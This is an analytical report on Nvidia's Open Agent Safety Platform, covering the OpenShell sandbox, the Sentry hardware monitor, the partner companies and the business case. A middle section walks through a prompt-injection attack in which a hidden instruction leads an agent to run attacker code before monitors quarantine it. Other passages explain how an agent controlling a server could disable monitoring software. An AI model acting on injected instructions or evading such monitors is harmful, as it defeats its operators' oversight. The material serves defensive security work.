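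OpenShell's integration into Arc seems to have been finished by December, even if customers were still waiting for it. The Nvidia post that describes OpenShell as "coming to" Arc also says ServiceNow built Arc on OpenShell from the ground up, and Delgado writes that Arc relies on OpenShell to enforce policy on local machines. The announcement therefore most likely concerned the integration's release to users.

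ServiceNow also contributes to OpenShell, though Nvidia's announcement specifies how SAP contributes but not how ServiceNow does. Both companies may gain some formal influence over the software. On 10 November Nvidia gave OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a nonprofit that looks after open-source infrastructure software, and Barkley (2026), in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*, writes that the organisations building OpenShell into their products will govern it. CNCF (2026) accepted it as a "Sandbox project", a name for the foundation's entry stage that doesn't refer to isolating agents. At the time of the September launch, integrators were building on young software. The latest version in Nvidia's documentation was 0.1.2, and developers conventionally use numbers below 1.0 for software that may still change a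 lot.

### Perplexity, Scale AI and SpaceXAI

In September, ServerNews named Perplexity but gave no details about it. In December, Delgado wrote that Perplexity was enabling OpenShell in its Portable Computer app for Windows, as a beta due later that week. The user sets the policy. Delgado's general example for local agents is a developer who lets a coding agent edit and test in one project folder without asking permission at each step, while the rest of the computer stays off limits.

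Windows users may eventually get two features beyond the sandbox. In June GamesBeat reported that OpenShell on Windows would send some queries to models on the user's own machine, in line with the user's privacy policy, and disguise personal information in queries to cloud models. Delgado doesn't list either among the features of Perplexity's beta.

Perplexity integrates OpenShell, one half of the platform. The other half, the independent monitor Sentry, needs a BlueField-4, which ordinary laptops don't have. Users of Portable Computer and Arc will therefore normally run OpenShell without Sentry.

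Scale AI supplies training data for AI models and sells AI systems to businesses and governments. ServerNews reports that it is building the platform's reference design into the layer of its Scale GenAI products that runs agents, which makes it an integrator. The reference design includes Sentry, so this could be the fullest adoption of the nine, though a company can follow a reference design in part. It is unclear from the announcement whether Scale AI's customers will get the BlueField hardware, only the OpenShell software, or Scale AI's own system modelled on both, so a customer that wants independent hardware monitoring would have to ask whether it is included.

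ServerNews devotes one sentence to SpaceXAI's use of the platform with Grok and the programming tool Cursor, and doesn't name any component or customer feature. Some support for Cursor may predate the partnership, because the *Supported Agents* page of NVIDIA's OpenShell documentation already included Cursor among its keywords in April.

"Uses" most naturally means that SpaceXAI itself runs agents under the platform. Nvidia says the platform covers agents "from testing to deployment", and several of the summer's incidents began in testing. SpaceXAI could be using it to contain new Grok models during tests, which would be more demanding than most of the uses described here because a developer tests a model before knowing how it will behave. The published sentence is equally consistent with a much more routine use, such as running finished coding agents in sandboxes.

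### Cognition and OpenClaw

Cognition makes Devin, an agent that writes software. ServerNews lists the company but gives no product, component or date. Nothing in the announcement connects Devin with OpenShell, though Cognition may well run Devin in a sandbox, since a coding agent is an obvious candidate for one.

OpenClaw's link to the platform is more concrete. Nvidia says OpenShell can run OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (another open-source coding agent) from the same starting image, with little reconfiguration between them. The image is a ready-made copy of the software a new sandbox needs, so anyone can run OpenClaw in a sandbox without preparing the environment from scratch. Nvidia also tuned one of its own models, Nemotron 3 Ultra, to work with OpenClaw and several other harnesses.

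All of that work was done for OpenClaw, and it could have been done without the OpenClaw project's help. The starting images are in a code repository under Nvidia's name. Outsiders may have contributed to them, but Nvidia credits nobody at OpenClaw in its description. OpenClaw therefore counts as listed only. Compatibility alone is weak evidence of partnership, since OpenAI's Codex runs from the same image.

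## What security, infrastructure, consulting and industrial companies contribute

A business running an agent in OpenShell also needs attack alerts, tests of its defences, suitable servers and, often, someone to install the software. The partners that don't build agents provide these. Red Hat, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks have each described their work with Nvidia's technology. For most of the others, the evidence of their involvement is that Nvidia named them.

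### DOCA, the software on the DPU

A DPU is a small computer with its own processor and memory, so it needs its own programs. Nvidia provides DOCA, a set of software libraries and ready-made services, for writing them. A security company that wants to inspect a server's traffic on a BlueField DPU can call DOCA functions instead of programming the chip from scratch.

Sentry's two main tools, the proxy Tower and the memory reader Argus, are parts of DOCA. In a post about a BlueField-4 system, CrowdStrike mentions two more parts: Vault, which controls access to files, and Flow, which isolates parts of the network.

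Tower may be the easiest of these for outsiders to work with. Nvidia based it on Envoy, an open-source proxy. Tower checks requests against rules for Open Policy Agent, an open-source tool many companies already use for other access decisions, so a security company could write rules for Tower without learning an Nvidia-only language.

DOCA and BlueField also have uses unrelated to agents. Ozery's *NVIDIA BlueField-Powered Cybersecurity and Acceleration Arrive on NVIDIA Enterprise AI Factory* lists nine software companies whose products worked with Nvidia's design for an "AI factory", its term for a data centre that runs AI. Check Point, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Red Hat are among them. A company's experience with BlueField is therefore weak evidence that it has done anything with OpenShell or Sentry.

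### From an agent's action to an analyst's alert

Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and other security software, makes a console called Cortex XSIAM. It collects records from a customer's computers, networks and cloud services, groups related ones and alerts the customer's security analysts. Palo Alto Networks has described using it with DOCA Argus.

Suppose the retailer's delivery agent receives a customer's message that contains a hidden instruction to download and run a program. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. The agent mistakes the hidden text for part of its task, and the rest could go as follows:

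1. The agent requests the download. The policy doesn't list the address, so OpenShell's supervisor refuses the request. Nvidia says OpenShell keeps an audit trail of every decision to allow or deny.
2. The attacker has also put a short program in the message itself. The agent saves it and runs it, because the retailer wrote a policy too loose to forbid this.
3. Argus, running on the DPU, reads the machine's memory and finds a process that is not on the retailer's list of approved software.
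4. Sentry combines the agent's messages, the refused download and the use of tools into one record. It can quarantine the agent at this point.
5. XSIAM receives the data from Argus. It has also received reports of similar refused downloads by two other agents, so it groups all three cases into one incident and raises an alert.
6. An analyst reads the alert, blocks the sender and asks for a tighter policy.

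The console is useful because it shows that two other agents received the same message. It comes too late to stop the first agent, which Sentry may have quarantined long before anyone reads the alert. Grouping the alerts matters because refusals are routine, and an analyst who received an alert for each one would soon ignore them all.

No single source describes the whole sequence. Nvidia describes the first four steps in separate posts, and Palo Alto Networks describes the link between Argus and XSIAM in a post from before the September launch. A machine-written summary of Nvidia's Sentry post mentions connections to "enterprise security platforms" without naming any. The link to XSIAM should also work in Sentry because Sentry includes Argus, but this is an inference.

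Palo Alto Networks also sells products that overlap with Nvidia's. Its post *Reinventing Security for the Agentic NVIDIA AI Factory* describes an AI Agent Gateway that controls an agent's tool calls, model access and outside connections under central policies. OpenShell's supervisor and Tower do something close to this. A customer using both companies' products would have to decide whose policies take precedence and keep the two sets consistent.

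In a spring 2026 comparison of security suppliers, VentureBeat treated Palo Alto Networks' enforcement on BlueField hardware as part of the AI factory design, separate from the OpenShell launch. Palo Alto Networks is thus a DOCA integrator. Nvidia's partner lists are the evidence for its involvement with the platform as a whole.

### Detection, policies and testing

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, watches computers for signs of intrusion. In March 2026, as Bushell-Embling (2026), in *CrowdStrike and NVIDIA develop secure-by-design AI blueprint*, reported, the two companies announced a blueprint for building Falcon's protection into OpenShell. VentureBeat counted four points at which it works:

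- Falcon's AI detection tool covers the agent's prompts, responses and actions.
- Its endpoint software protects the machine itself, where that is one of Nvidia's DGX Spark or DGX Station desktop computers.
- Its cloud software covers deployments of AI-Q, an Nvidia blueprint for building agents.
- Its identity software sets the limits of each agent's privileges.

This is broad, but it doesn't provide the independence that Sentry offers. Endpoint software normally runs on the computer it protects, so an agent that takes control of the computer may be able to switch the software off. Running Falcon on a DPU would avoid this, and CRN's *CrowdStrike, WWT And Others Tap Nvidia's Cybersecurity AI Platform* reported a plan to do so on the older BlueField-3. In its later post on BlueField-4, CrowdStrike said the companies were "actively exploring" how to send data from Argus to Falcon, so that connection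 was still far from finished.

CrowdStrike is an integrator in the March blueprint. Nvidia also listed it as an adopter in December, so it may run its own agents in OpenShell too. CrowdStrike's SafeMind is a separate project that is easy to confuse with this work. Nvidia describes it as a set of defensive AI models that CrowdStrike trained from Nvidia's open Nemotron models, using its own threat data. CrowdStrike can therefore be called a customer of Nvidia's models, but SafeMind is not evidence about OpenShell or Sentry.

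Cisco contributes a narrower part, which VentureBeat describes as an independent guardrail at the prompt layer, meaning a filter on the text that goes into a model. The filter might catch the hidden instruction in the customer's message before the agent acts on it, which a policy on files and networks cannot do, but it might also miss a reworded version. According to the December release, security models from Cisco and other companies ran up to 20 times faster on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX. An agent may take hundreds of steps, so a filter that adds a second to each would make the agent too slow for many uses.

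Before the September launch, Nvidia said it was working with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google Cloud, Microsoft Security and TrendAI to align the management and enforcement of policies for agents. This could mean that a security team writes a rule once, in the console it already uses, and OpenShell enforces it. It could equally mean that the companies are agreeing on formats and have no product yet. Google is not among the known names in the September count, but Google Cloud's place on this list makes Google somewhat more likely to be one of the unnamed majority.

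Two kinds of testing are partly documented. Palo Alto Networks offers AI Red Teaming, which simulates attacks on a customer's agents to find weaknesses. VentureBeat reports that WWT, a technology services company, tests the full set of products together in a live environment before a customer deploys them.

Irregular and Armadin would also be natural testers. Irregular tests AI models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, while Armadin uses AI agents to attack clients' systems, with permission, and report the weak points. But the evidence for both companies' involvement is Nvidia's list, and ServerNews, which reproduces the names, gives no product or task for either. They could be testing OpenShell or, as a sensible precaution, running their own attacking agents inside it. Customers would learn more from a published test in which a capable agent tried to break out of OpenShell than from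 another integration.

More security companies were named in October. Gibson lists 1Password, which manages passwords, and Check Point, which sells firewalls, among the partners for the OpenShell Reference Architecture. Neither is among the 38 organisations that the launch reports named, so they may have joined after the launch or may already have been in the September count.

### Red Hat: packaging and code

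Red Hat sells supported versions of open-source software to companies that don't want to assemble and maintain it themselves. Red Hat (2026) announced Red Hat AI Factory with NVIDIA in February. The product combines the two companies' AI software so that a customer can build and run AI applications on its own servers or in a cloud.

Red Hat's AI Factory is linked to the safety platform through DOCA and OpenShell, and the DOCA link is older than the platform. When Red Hat announced that AI Factory was available, it said the package included DOCA's services to protect AI software while it runs. OpenShell came later. In May, Red Hat said that joint engineering work to integrate it was "underway", and in September ServerNews reported that the product used both.

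ServerNews doesn't mention Sentry, which needs a BlueField-4, in connection with AI Factory. In an earlier announcement about OpenShift, its software for running applications across many servers, Red Hat described BlueField-4 and "deeper DOCA integration" as still to come. On 21 October Red Hat (2026) announced support for the Vera Rubin systems in Nvidia's OpenShell Reference Architecture. That design includes Sentry, but Red Hat's support for it doesn't mean that every AI Factory installation includes Sentry.

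Red Hat also says it contributes to OpenShell's code, calling itself "a key contributor to the OpenShell upstream open source project" in the May announcement. "Upstream" means the original, shared version of the software, from which companies make their own packages. Improvements there also reach Red Hat's competitors, such as Canonical and SUSE, whose operating systems can run OpenShell. How much Red Hat has contributed isn't clear from this description, but readers could measure it using OpenShell's public GitHub repository, which records who made each change.

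In a later press article, *Prompt injection attacks drive Red Hat and Nvidia's OpenShell*, Stevens (2026) writes that prompt injection attacks pushed the two companies to develop OpenShell. This makes Red Hat sound like a joint inventor, but Red Hat's own announcement credits Nvidia with founding the project, so "contributor" is the safer description. Red Hat has still committed itself in public more than most partners have. On the day of the September launch, it published *Why Red Hat is building secure agent onboarding* (Ben Brahim, 2026), a post on securing agents with OpenShell.

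Red Hat also offers "confidential containers" in AI Factory as a technology preview, but these may not combine easily with Nvidia's protection. Confidential computing encrypts a program's memory while the program runs, so that other software on the machine cannot read it, even after a break-in. Argus works by reading the memory of the agent's environment from outside, so it presumably could not read the encrypted memory either, unless Nvidia has built an exception. Red Hat presents confidential containers and DOCA's runtime protection as layers of one defence, but customers who plan to use both on the same agent should find out how they work together.

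### Who hosts the platform

Microsoft's main job is to make OpenShell work on Windows. OpenShell restricts an agent through the operating system's kernel, and Windows has a different kernel from Linux. In June, Nvidia said it was working with Microsoft on personal agents for Windows, with OpenShell and new security features. By October, according to Gibson, the architecture ran on Windows using Microsoft Execution Containers, which presumably provide the isolation that Linux's own controls provide elsewhere. Microsoft is therefore an integrator and probably a contributor.

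Microsoft can also host the platform. Gibson reports that the architecture can run on Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. Compatibility alone doesn't make a cloud company a partner, because a customer can rent a server from Amazon and install open-source software on it without Amazon's help.

Accounts of the launch mention CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's hardware, only as an ecosystem participant. According to a machine-written summary of Nvidia's October post, CoreWeave has since compared Nvidia's Vera CPU with a leading x86 processor. It found that sandboxes started more than three times as fast on Vera, agents completed their loops 1.8 times as fast, and one rack supported over 11,000 agent environments at once. Start-up time matters when every task or subagent gets a new sandbox, because developers may reuse old sandboxes or go without them if new ones start slowly.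 The measurements don't test whether the sandboxes contain agents securely.

Nvidia's lists include IBM but name no IBM product. These lists are the evidence for IBM's own part, which is separate from the work of its subsidiary, Red Hat.

Dell and HPE both offer a new server design, the Vera RTX PRO Server, which Nvidia presents as a way to make agents faster rather than safer. Dell has a closer connection through Red Hat, which named Dell, Cisco and Lenovo among the manufacturers supporting AI Factory. A customer could run Red Hat's package, which includes OpenShell, on a Dell server. The only evidence that Dell sells the two together as a safety product is Nvidia's list.

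HPE offered its most specific work on agent security to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and others formed in July, so it does not count as a contribution to the Open Agent Safety Platform. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) links HPE to the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, a standard for workload identity. The standard gives each program a verifiable identity, so that a database, for example, can check which agent is asking for records. It would fit well with OpenShell.

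### Consultancies, engineering companies, a bank and robot makers

Most of the remaining partners use or advise on technology in other industries. The table shows the evidence for each company's part in the platform. "Named" means the evidence is that Nvidia named the company, which may be doing more than the table shows.

| Organisation | Business | Evidence | Involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, Deloitte | Consulting | Named | Listed only |
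| EY | Consulting and accounting | Adopter of OpenShell in December | User, adviser or both |
| Cadence | Chip-design software | Integration reported at launch | Integrator |
| Synopsys | Chip-design software | Named | Listed only |
| Dassault Systèmes, Siemens | Product-design and industrial software | Named | Listed only |
| JPMorganChase | Banking | Named | Listed only |
| Figure | Humanoid robots | Named | Listed only |
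| Gecko Robotics | Inspection robots | Use reported at launch | User |
| Rockwell Automation, Skild AI | Factory automation; AI for robots | Adopters of OpenShell in December | User or integrator |
| Energy companies | Energy supply | None identified | Unknown |

Deloitte is listed without detail, but it has worked with Nvidia's security products before. NVIDIA's *Safety First* names it, with CrowdStrike and others, as an adopter of an earlier system that used BlueField to protect critical infrastructure, such as factories and utilities. Deloitte could use the new platform in the same way, and may already be advising clients on it, but its earlier work only makes this plausible.

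Engineering software companies have an obvious use for containment. A chip-design agent may need to read a company's complete design for an unreleased processor, which would be very valuable to a competitor. The agent couldn't do its job if those files were restricted, so nearly all the protection has to come from limiting where it can send data. On the available evidence, Cadence has gone furthest of the four. Siemens and Synopsys also joined the July alliance, which indicates that they are interested in the subject but doesn't show that they use OpenShell.

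JPMorganChase is the only bank among the known names. Mascellino reports Nvidia's statement that organisations in financial services are "working with the technology". JPMorganChase is the obvious candidate, but Nvidia doesn't name any organisation in the statement. Even if Nvidia was referring to JPMorganChase, "working with" could mean a small trial on invented data.

The same Nvidia statement covers robotics, including systems that act in the physical world. The best documented case is Gecko Robotics, which uses the platform to govern the AI that controls its robots. ServerNews names Figure but gives no details about it.

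Stopping a delivery agent in the middle of a task makes a customer wait longer for an answer, but if Sentry stops an agent that is controlling a walking robot, the robot may fall on someone. A company like Figure would need a fallback that works without the agent, such as a simple program that makes the robot stand still or sit down, and the quarantine would have to hand over control to it. The company would also have to decide what should happen to any heavy object the robot is holding.

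Nvidia says energy organisations are working with the technology, and Abinaya includes energy providers among the platform's backers, but neither names one. Some may use the technology through a supplier. The named adopters in Nvidia's earlier security programme for critical infrastructure were security and services companies such as Armis, whose product CRN describes as protecting energy and manufacturing sites. An electricity company that bought such a product would depend on Nvidia's technology without appearing on any list of Nvidia's partners.

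## Whether Nvidia is extending its ecosystem into agent security

A technology company's ecosystem consists of the other companies whose products depend on or connect to its own. CrowdStrike is part of Nvidia's ecosystem because its Falcon software works with OpenShell. Signing a joint statement with Nvidia does not make a company part of the ecosystem if none of its products work with Nvidia's technology. An extension into agent security would therefore show up as new product connections in that field. Those connections would matter most to Nvidia's business if they led customers to its hardware.

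### From March to December 2026

| Date | Announcement | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | Agent Toolkit, including OpenShell | CrowdStrike and others |
| 1 June | Further uses of OpenShell | Microsoft, Canonical, Red Hat and several makers of engineering software |
| 27 July | Open Secure AI Alliance | About 30 to 44 in early counts, more than 120 by 4 August |
| 28 September | Open Agent Safety Platform | More than 100, of which 38 are known by name |
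| 21 October | OpenShell Reference Architecture | Partners now include OpenAI, Google and Meta |
| 1 December | Adopters of OpenShell | Ten American companies |

Security was part of Nvidia's agent software from the start. *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane* (Ashley, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Futurum, describes the Agent Toolkit as consisting of OpenShell, NemoClaw and AI-Q, a blueprint for research agents. NemoClaw bundles OpenShell with Nvidia's open Nemotron models, and OpenClaw users can install it with one command. In March OpenShell already had its sandbox, its policy engine and a privacy router, which chooses between local and outside models for each query.

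The early users had looser ties to OpenShell than the launch of a security runtime might suggest. AI News cited the health-data company IQVIA, which had more than 150 agents in its own teams and at its clients, but that figure doesn't show how many ran in OpenShell. ServiceNow and Salesforce were using Nvidia's Nemotron models in production, according to Futurum's *At GTC 2026, NVIDIA Stakes Its Claim on Autonomous Agent Infrastructure*, but companies can use those models without Nvidia's sandbox.

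The June connections were closer. Nvidia (2026) announced that Cadence was using OpenShell to secure ChipStack, an agent that designs and checks chips, and that Nvidia was the first customer to verify its designs with ChipStack. Dassault Systèmes was building NemoClaw and OpenShell into the agent version of its 3DEXPERIENCE design software, and Siemens was putting both into an agent for designing chips and circuit boards. Dassault and Siemens therefore count as integrators, although Nvidia only named them in its September lists. The manufacturer Foxconn was using OpenShell's controls in an agent for running factories.

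The Open Secure AI Alliance has a different purpose. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* says members will use open technologies to fix and disclose software vulnerabilities. Its main example is the breach at Hugging Face, where closed AI tools blocked the company's attempt to analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead examined more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions using GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, which it ran on its own machines.

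Membership grew quickly. Nvidia's page lists 121 organisations besides Nvidia, all as "inaugural partners", including later members such as Amazon and Visa. Those two joined in August, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

Counting all 121 alliance members as part of Nvidia's ecosystem would greatly overstate its size. The August post describes contributions from 18 members other than Nvidia, and only three of these contributions connect to Nvidia's technology. Okta, which makes login software, is showing how agents inside an OpenShell sandbox can sign in to business applications. Cisco's DefenseClaw adds a layer of governance on top of OpenShell. CrowdStrike is adapting a Nemotron model for cyber defence. The other 15 members' tools have no stated link to Nvidia. For example, Uber's system for detecting misbehaving agents already covers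 more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

The most notable new names appeared in October. 凤凰网 lists OpenAI, Google and Meta, along with Anthropic, among the model developers taking part in the OpenShell Reference Architecture. The first three were not among the known names in September. The article doesn't describe what any of them does, and OpenAI's Codex could already run in OpenShell without OpenAI's help, so their involvement may be limited. Amazon, the other large company missing in September, had joined the alliance by October. It contributed a toolkit for building agents and Cedar, a language for writing access rules, neither of which depends on Nvidia's products.

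### How many of the September names were new

Of the 38 organisations known by name from the September launch, 22 also appear on the alliance's list. Dassault Systèmes isn't on that list but was in the June release. That leaves 15 that appear in neither:

- AI developers and data suppliers: Anthropic and Scale AI
- Chips and cloud computing: AMD, Arm, CoreWeave and Oracle
- Consulting and banking: Accenture, Deloitte, EY and JPMorganChase
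- Robotics and industry: Figure, Gecko Robotics and Hitachi
- Security testing: Armadin and Irregular

The companies named in March don't change this count, because CrowdStrike, Salesforce and ServiceNow were all on the alliance's list by September and IQVIA isn't among the 38.

At most 15 of the 38 companies were new to Nvidia's ecosystem, since a company can be new to these announcements but already be a customer or supplier of Nvidia. CoreWeave already rented out Nvidia's hardware, and Deloitte had adopted an earlier BlueField security system. AI News reported support for the Agent Toolkit on four clouds, including Oracle's. Anthropic's case is less clear, because customers could run Claude Code in OpenShell in March, but Anthropic had no announced role in making that work.

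The proportion of newcomers in the full count could be very different, because at least 63 of the "more than 100" organisations remain unnamed. The alliance has 99 members besides the 22 in the overlap, so the unnamed group could consist entirely of alliance members or contain none. If the total was 101, between 15% and 77% of the partners were new to Nvidia's agent-security announcements. That range is too wide to show whether Nvidia mainly recruited new companies for the September launch or mainly relabelled old ones.

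Of the ten adopters Nvidia named in December, seven are on the alliance's list and EY was among the September names. Only Rockwell Automation and Skild AI had not appeared on an earlier list. Both work on physical machines, as do Figure and Gecko Robotics, so the partner lists have grown most clearly in robotics and factories.

Nvidia is extending its ecosystem into agent security, in that more companies' products connect to OpenShell now than in March. Much of the visible growth comes from existing partners adding another connection to Nvidia. Several partners had started this work before the September launch, which gave it a name and added a hardware monitor.

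### Whether the platform draws customers towards Nvidia hardware

A business can download OpenShell for nothing, so Nvidia has to earn its return elsewhere. The obvious candidate is hardware, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Businesses will hold back from giving agents important work until they can contain them.
2. Many will choose OpenShell because it is free and works with the agents they already have.
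3. OpenShell runs best on Nvidia's Vera processors.
4. Sentry, the other half of the platform, requires Nvidia's BlueField-4.
5. Customers who want the whole platform will therefore buy Nvidia hardware.

Nvidia itself argues for the first premise. *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Program to secure agents* (Takahashi, 2026) quotes Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice president of enterprise AI, who told reporters that an agent "cannot be expected to fully police its own behavior". The summer's incidents support his case for containment, but they don't show that customers will wait for it. Many programmers adopted coding agents before OpenShell existed. The premise is more plausible for banks and hospitals, where a mistake can attract a regulator's attention.

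The second premise depends on the alternatives to OpenShell. Ashley argues that the free licence lets any cloud provider or maker of agent software integrate OpenShell without negotiating a contract. But the large cloud providers sell their own environments for running agents, and a customer that already uses one may see little reason to add another layer. In March Ashley estimated that the providers had about a year to match OpenShell's depth of control or leave that layer to Nvidia. By the end of October Google had Agent Compute Engine, with a sandbox that offers one of OpenShell's main selling points, keeping credentials for other systems out of the agent's reach.

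Evidence for the third premise comes mostly from Nvidia. ServerNews relays the company's statement that OpenShell's checks take very little extra time and computing power on Vera. It gives no comparable figure for Intel or AMD processors, so a customer can't tell how much speed they would lose on those chips. CoreWeave's start-up tests suggest that Vera has a real advantage for businesses that start thousands of sandboxes. A retailer with a few delivery agents probably wouldn't notice the difference, because the agents spend most of their time waiting for the model's reply.

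The fourth premise is the strongest because it describes a requirement. Nvidia's launch post defines the platform as OpenShell on Vera combined with Sentry on BlueField-4. A BlueField-4 card in an older server might not sit on the machine's only path to the model, and Sentry would then receive only the traffic the owner routed through it. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* that the October design also includes Vera Rubin systems. A customer that followed the whole design would therefore buy three kinds of Nvidia hardware.

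So the conclusion holds for customers who want Sentry but is weak for those content with OpenShell. It is harder to judge how much extra hardware Nvidia will sell. Many companies that run large models already own Nvidia's graphics processors, so the platform could mainly lead them to buy a Vera processor instead of one from AMD or Intel. A company that rents access to Claude and runs its agents on ordinary servers may own no Nvidia hardware, and Sentry would give it a first reason to buy some.

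Nvidia markets its agent security software together with its hardware. Delgado announced OpenShell's arrival in Perplexity's and ServiceNow's desktop agents in a post that also promoted RTX Spark laptops and the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. According to 凤凰网, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the October launch that companies preparing to deploy agents on a large scale need safety and control built into the computing architecture. This is a defensible engineering view, but Nvidia sells computing architecture and would benefit if customers accepted it.

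### What a company gets without Nvidia hardware

A company without Nvidia hardware can still use much of the platform. Developers can adapt OpenShell to Arm and Intel processors, and 凤凰网 reports that the October architecture supports Linux and Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many servers. OpenShell's product page also mentions air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks. Supporting Arm takes Nvidia little extra work because Vera uses Arm's instruction set, so support for Intel is better evidence that Nvidia wants OpenShell to spread beyond its own customers.

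| Function | Ordinary Arm or x86 server | Nvidia's full design |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, policy checks and audit trail | OpenShell | OpenShell |
| Choice of model and agent | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor on hardware the agent can't reach | Customer must arrange it | Sentry on BlueField-4 |
| Inspection of the server's memory from outside | Not included | DOCA Argus |
| Quarantine that still works after the agent takes over the server | Customer must arrange it | Sentry |

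Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples runs its delivery agent on an Intel server. If the agent gained control of the server, the retailer would depend on defences outside that server, such as the courier's own limits on redirections.

Ordinary equipment can close part of that gap. The retailer could route all the agent's requests to its model through a second server that could log them and cut the connection. This would copy the most useful feature of Sentry's position, although the second server would add some delay and couldn't inspect the first server's memory. AMD and Intel also make processors like Nvidia's DPUs. A developer could write a similar monitor for one of those, but would have to redo much of the work because Sentry depends on DOCA.

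### Open code, open governance and open hardware

The "open" in the platform's name covers less than it might seem to, because a product can have open code, open governance or open hardware without the other two. Code is open when anyone may read, change and redistribute it. Governance is open when people outside the founding company help decide what goes into the official version. Hardware is open when its makers publish the designs so that others can manufacture it.

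Nvidia released OpenShell under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the software, even in a product they sell, as long as they keep the licence and the required notices. A dissatisfied company could copy the code and develop it separately, which is called forking. Ashley warned in March that if OpenShell stayed at the quality of a developer preview, somebody else might fork it and make that version the industry standard. The option to fork protects customers because Nvidia can't withdraw the published code or start charging for that version.

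The licence doesn't require Nvidia to accept anyone's changes. If AMD had written an improvement for its own processors in June, Nvidia could have rejected it, and AMD would have had to maintain its own copy. SAP's engineers were already working on the code with Nvidia's, but at Nvidia's invitation. Nvidia opened the project's governance only on 10 November, when it gave OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. Nvidia no longer owns the project outright, but it will probably keep much of its influence for a while because its engineers wrote the software and know it best.

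Ashley compares OpenShell's prospects with those of Linux and Kubernetes, which became standards partly because rival companies could all build on them. Kubernetes is the closer parallel because Google created it and gave it to the same foundation, and Amazon and Microsoft went on to sell Kubernetes services that compete with Google's. Nvidia's rivals could likewise sell products built on OpenShell. The comparison fits only half of the platform, however, because the other half runs only on Nvidia's hardware, and Kubernetes had no companion product tied to Google's.

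The platform's hardware isn't open. Vera and BlueField-4 are Nvidia's own products, and other companies can't manufacture them from published plans. Nvidia calls the platform an open reference system design, but "open" there refers to the blueprint, which shows builders how to combine parts they must still buy from Nvidia. OpenShell's licence doesn't necessarily cover Sentry, so a company planning to modify Sentry's code should check its licence first.

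These differences matter for a concern that Ashley raised before the donation. OpenShell can run agents from Anthropic and OpenAI without changes, so if businesses made it their standard environment, Nvidia would control the limits on what other companies' models can do. Such control now seems less likely, because a foundation oversees OpenShell and anyone can fork it. The concern remains for Sentry, because a business that relies on it to stop a runaway agent depends on Nvidia for repairs, updates and replacement parts.

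### Nvidia's case and the doubts about it

The Straits Times reports that Huang presents AI safety as an engineering problem that can be solved without slowing progress. He goes further in a statement that Takahashi quotes, saying society will gain AI's full potential only "if we solve AI safety". If he is right, Nvidia and its customers share an interest in safety for now. Businesses that trust their agents will run more of them, which takes more computing power, and an agent that causes a disaster would hurt all chip sellers.

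The case is most convincing for tools and information that companies share. In August, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco and Red Hat, began drafting guidelines with the Linux Foundation for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. The exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, warn those affected, look for controls that fail repeatedly and publish recommendations. If an agent at one company found a way out of its sandbox, other companies could close the same gap before their own agents reached it. Aviation has long used confidential near-miss reports in a similar way. The exchange was still a proposal, and nothing in it requires BlueField or any other Nvidia product.

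Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models that some other developers don't share. In its founding statement, the alliance asks policymakers not to place blanket restrictions on the most advanced open models. Tech Wire Asia (2026) contrasts Huang's public support for open AI with the position of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have argued that some advanced models need tighter controls. It also notes that Nvidia supplies hardware for both open and proprietary models. Restrictions could still reduce Nvidia's sales, because a company that runs an open model itself needs hardware to do so. The Hugging Face breach is evidence that defenders sometimes need advanced open models, but Nvidia isn't a neutral judge of how tightly those models should be restricted.

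Companies can work together on containment while disagreeing about open models, so Anthropic's presence among the September partners is not evidence that it now shares Huang's view of them.

Independent doubts are more about whether OpenShell has been proven in practice than about its design. Ashley admired the architecture, but before treating OpenShell as a foundation for the industry he wanted outside security audits, working deployments in regulated industries and better tools for observing what agents do. Nvidia has since made the most progress on observation, through Sentry's activity records and audit events that teams can follow in Slack. For regulated industries, it has shown a demonstration with Anthropic, which falls short of a working deployment. An outside audit would be worth more to a cautious buyer than another list of partners. Ashley also warned that companies relying on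 NemoClaw alone would be underprotected, because controls have to begin when developers plan and build an agent. He discloses that Futurum does business with many technology companies, including ones he writes about.

In the spring, Futurum left open whether large software companies would adopt Nvidia's runtime or build their own. AI News described the Agent Toolkit as part of a stack that Nvidia wants to place underneath business software. SAP, ServiceNow and Salesforce have since connected products to OpenShell, which is good for Nvidia but may not be permanent. SAP has put OpenShell inside its own Joule Studio runtime, so it could later switch to another sandbox, or to its own fork of OpenShell, without making customers change the tool they use to build agents.

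## How the press described the launch, and whether the platform blocks attacks

The general press wrote less about Nvidia's ecosystem than about the agents Nvidia promised to restrain. Reports published from 28 to 30 September 2026 described the launch in three ways: Nvidia was gathering an industry around its security tools, it was reining in "rogue" agents, or it had found a way to prevent attacks. The difference matters to anyone considering the platform, because software that restrains a company's own agents may do nothing to stop an intruder's.

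### Ecosystem, rogue agents and attacks

Coverage of the partner ecosystem appeared mainly in trade publications. Abinaya writes of support from "across the AI ecosystem", and Daws puts the partners in his headline. The fullest account came slightly later, on 1 October, in Kerravala's (2026) *Nvidia built the AI factory*, an analysis for Network World. Kerravala points out that Nvidia has supplied security technology for years, while companies such as Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and Fortinet built their own products on it. Nobody thought of Nvidia as a security company, and Kerravala thinks the launch should change that.

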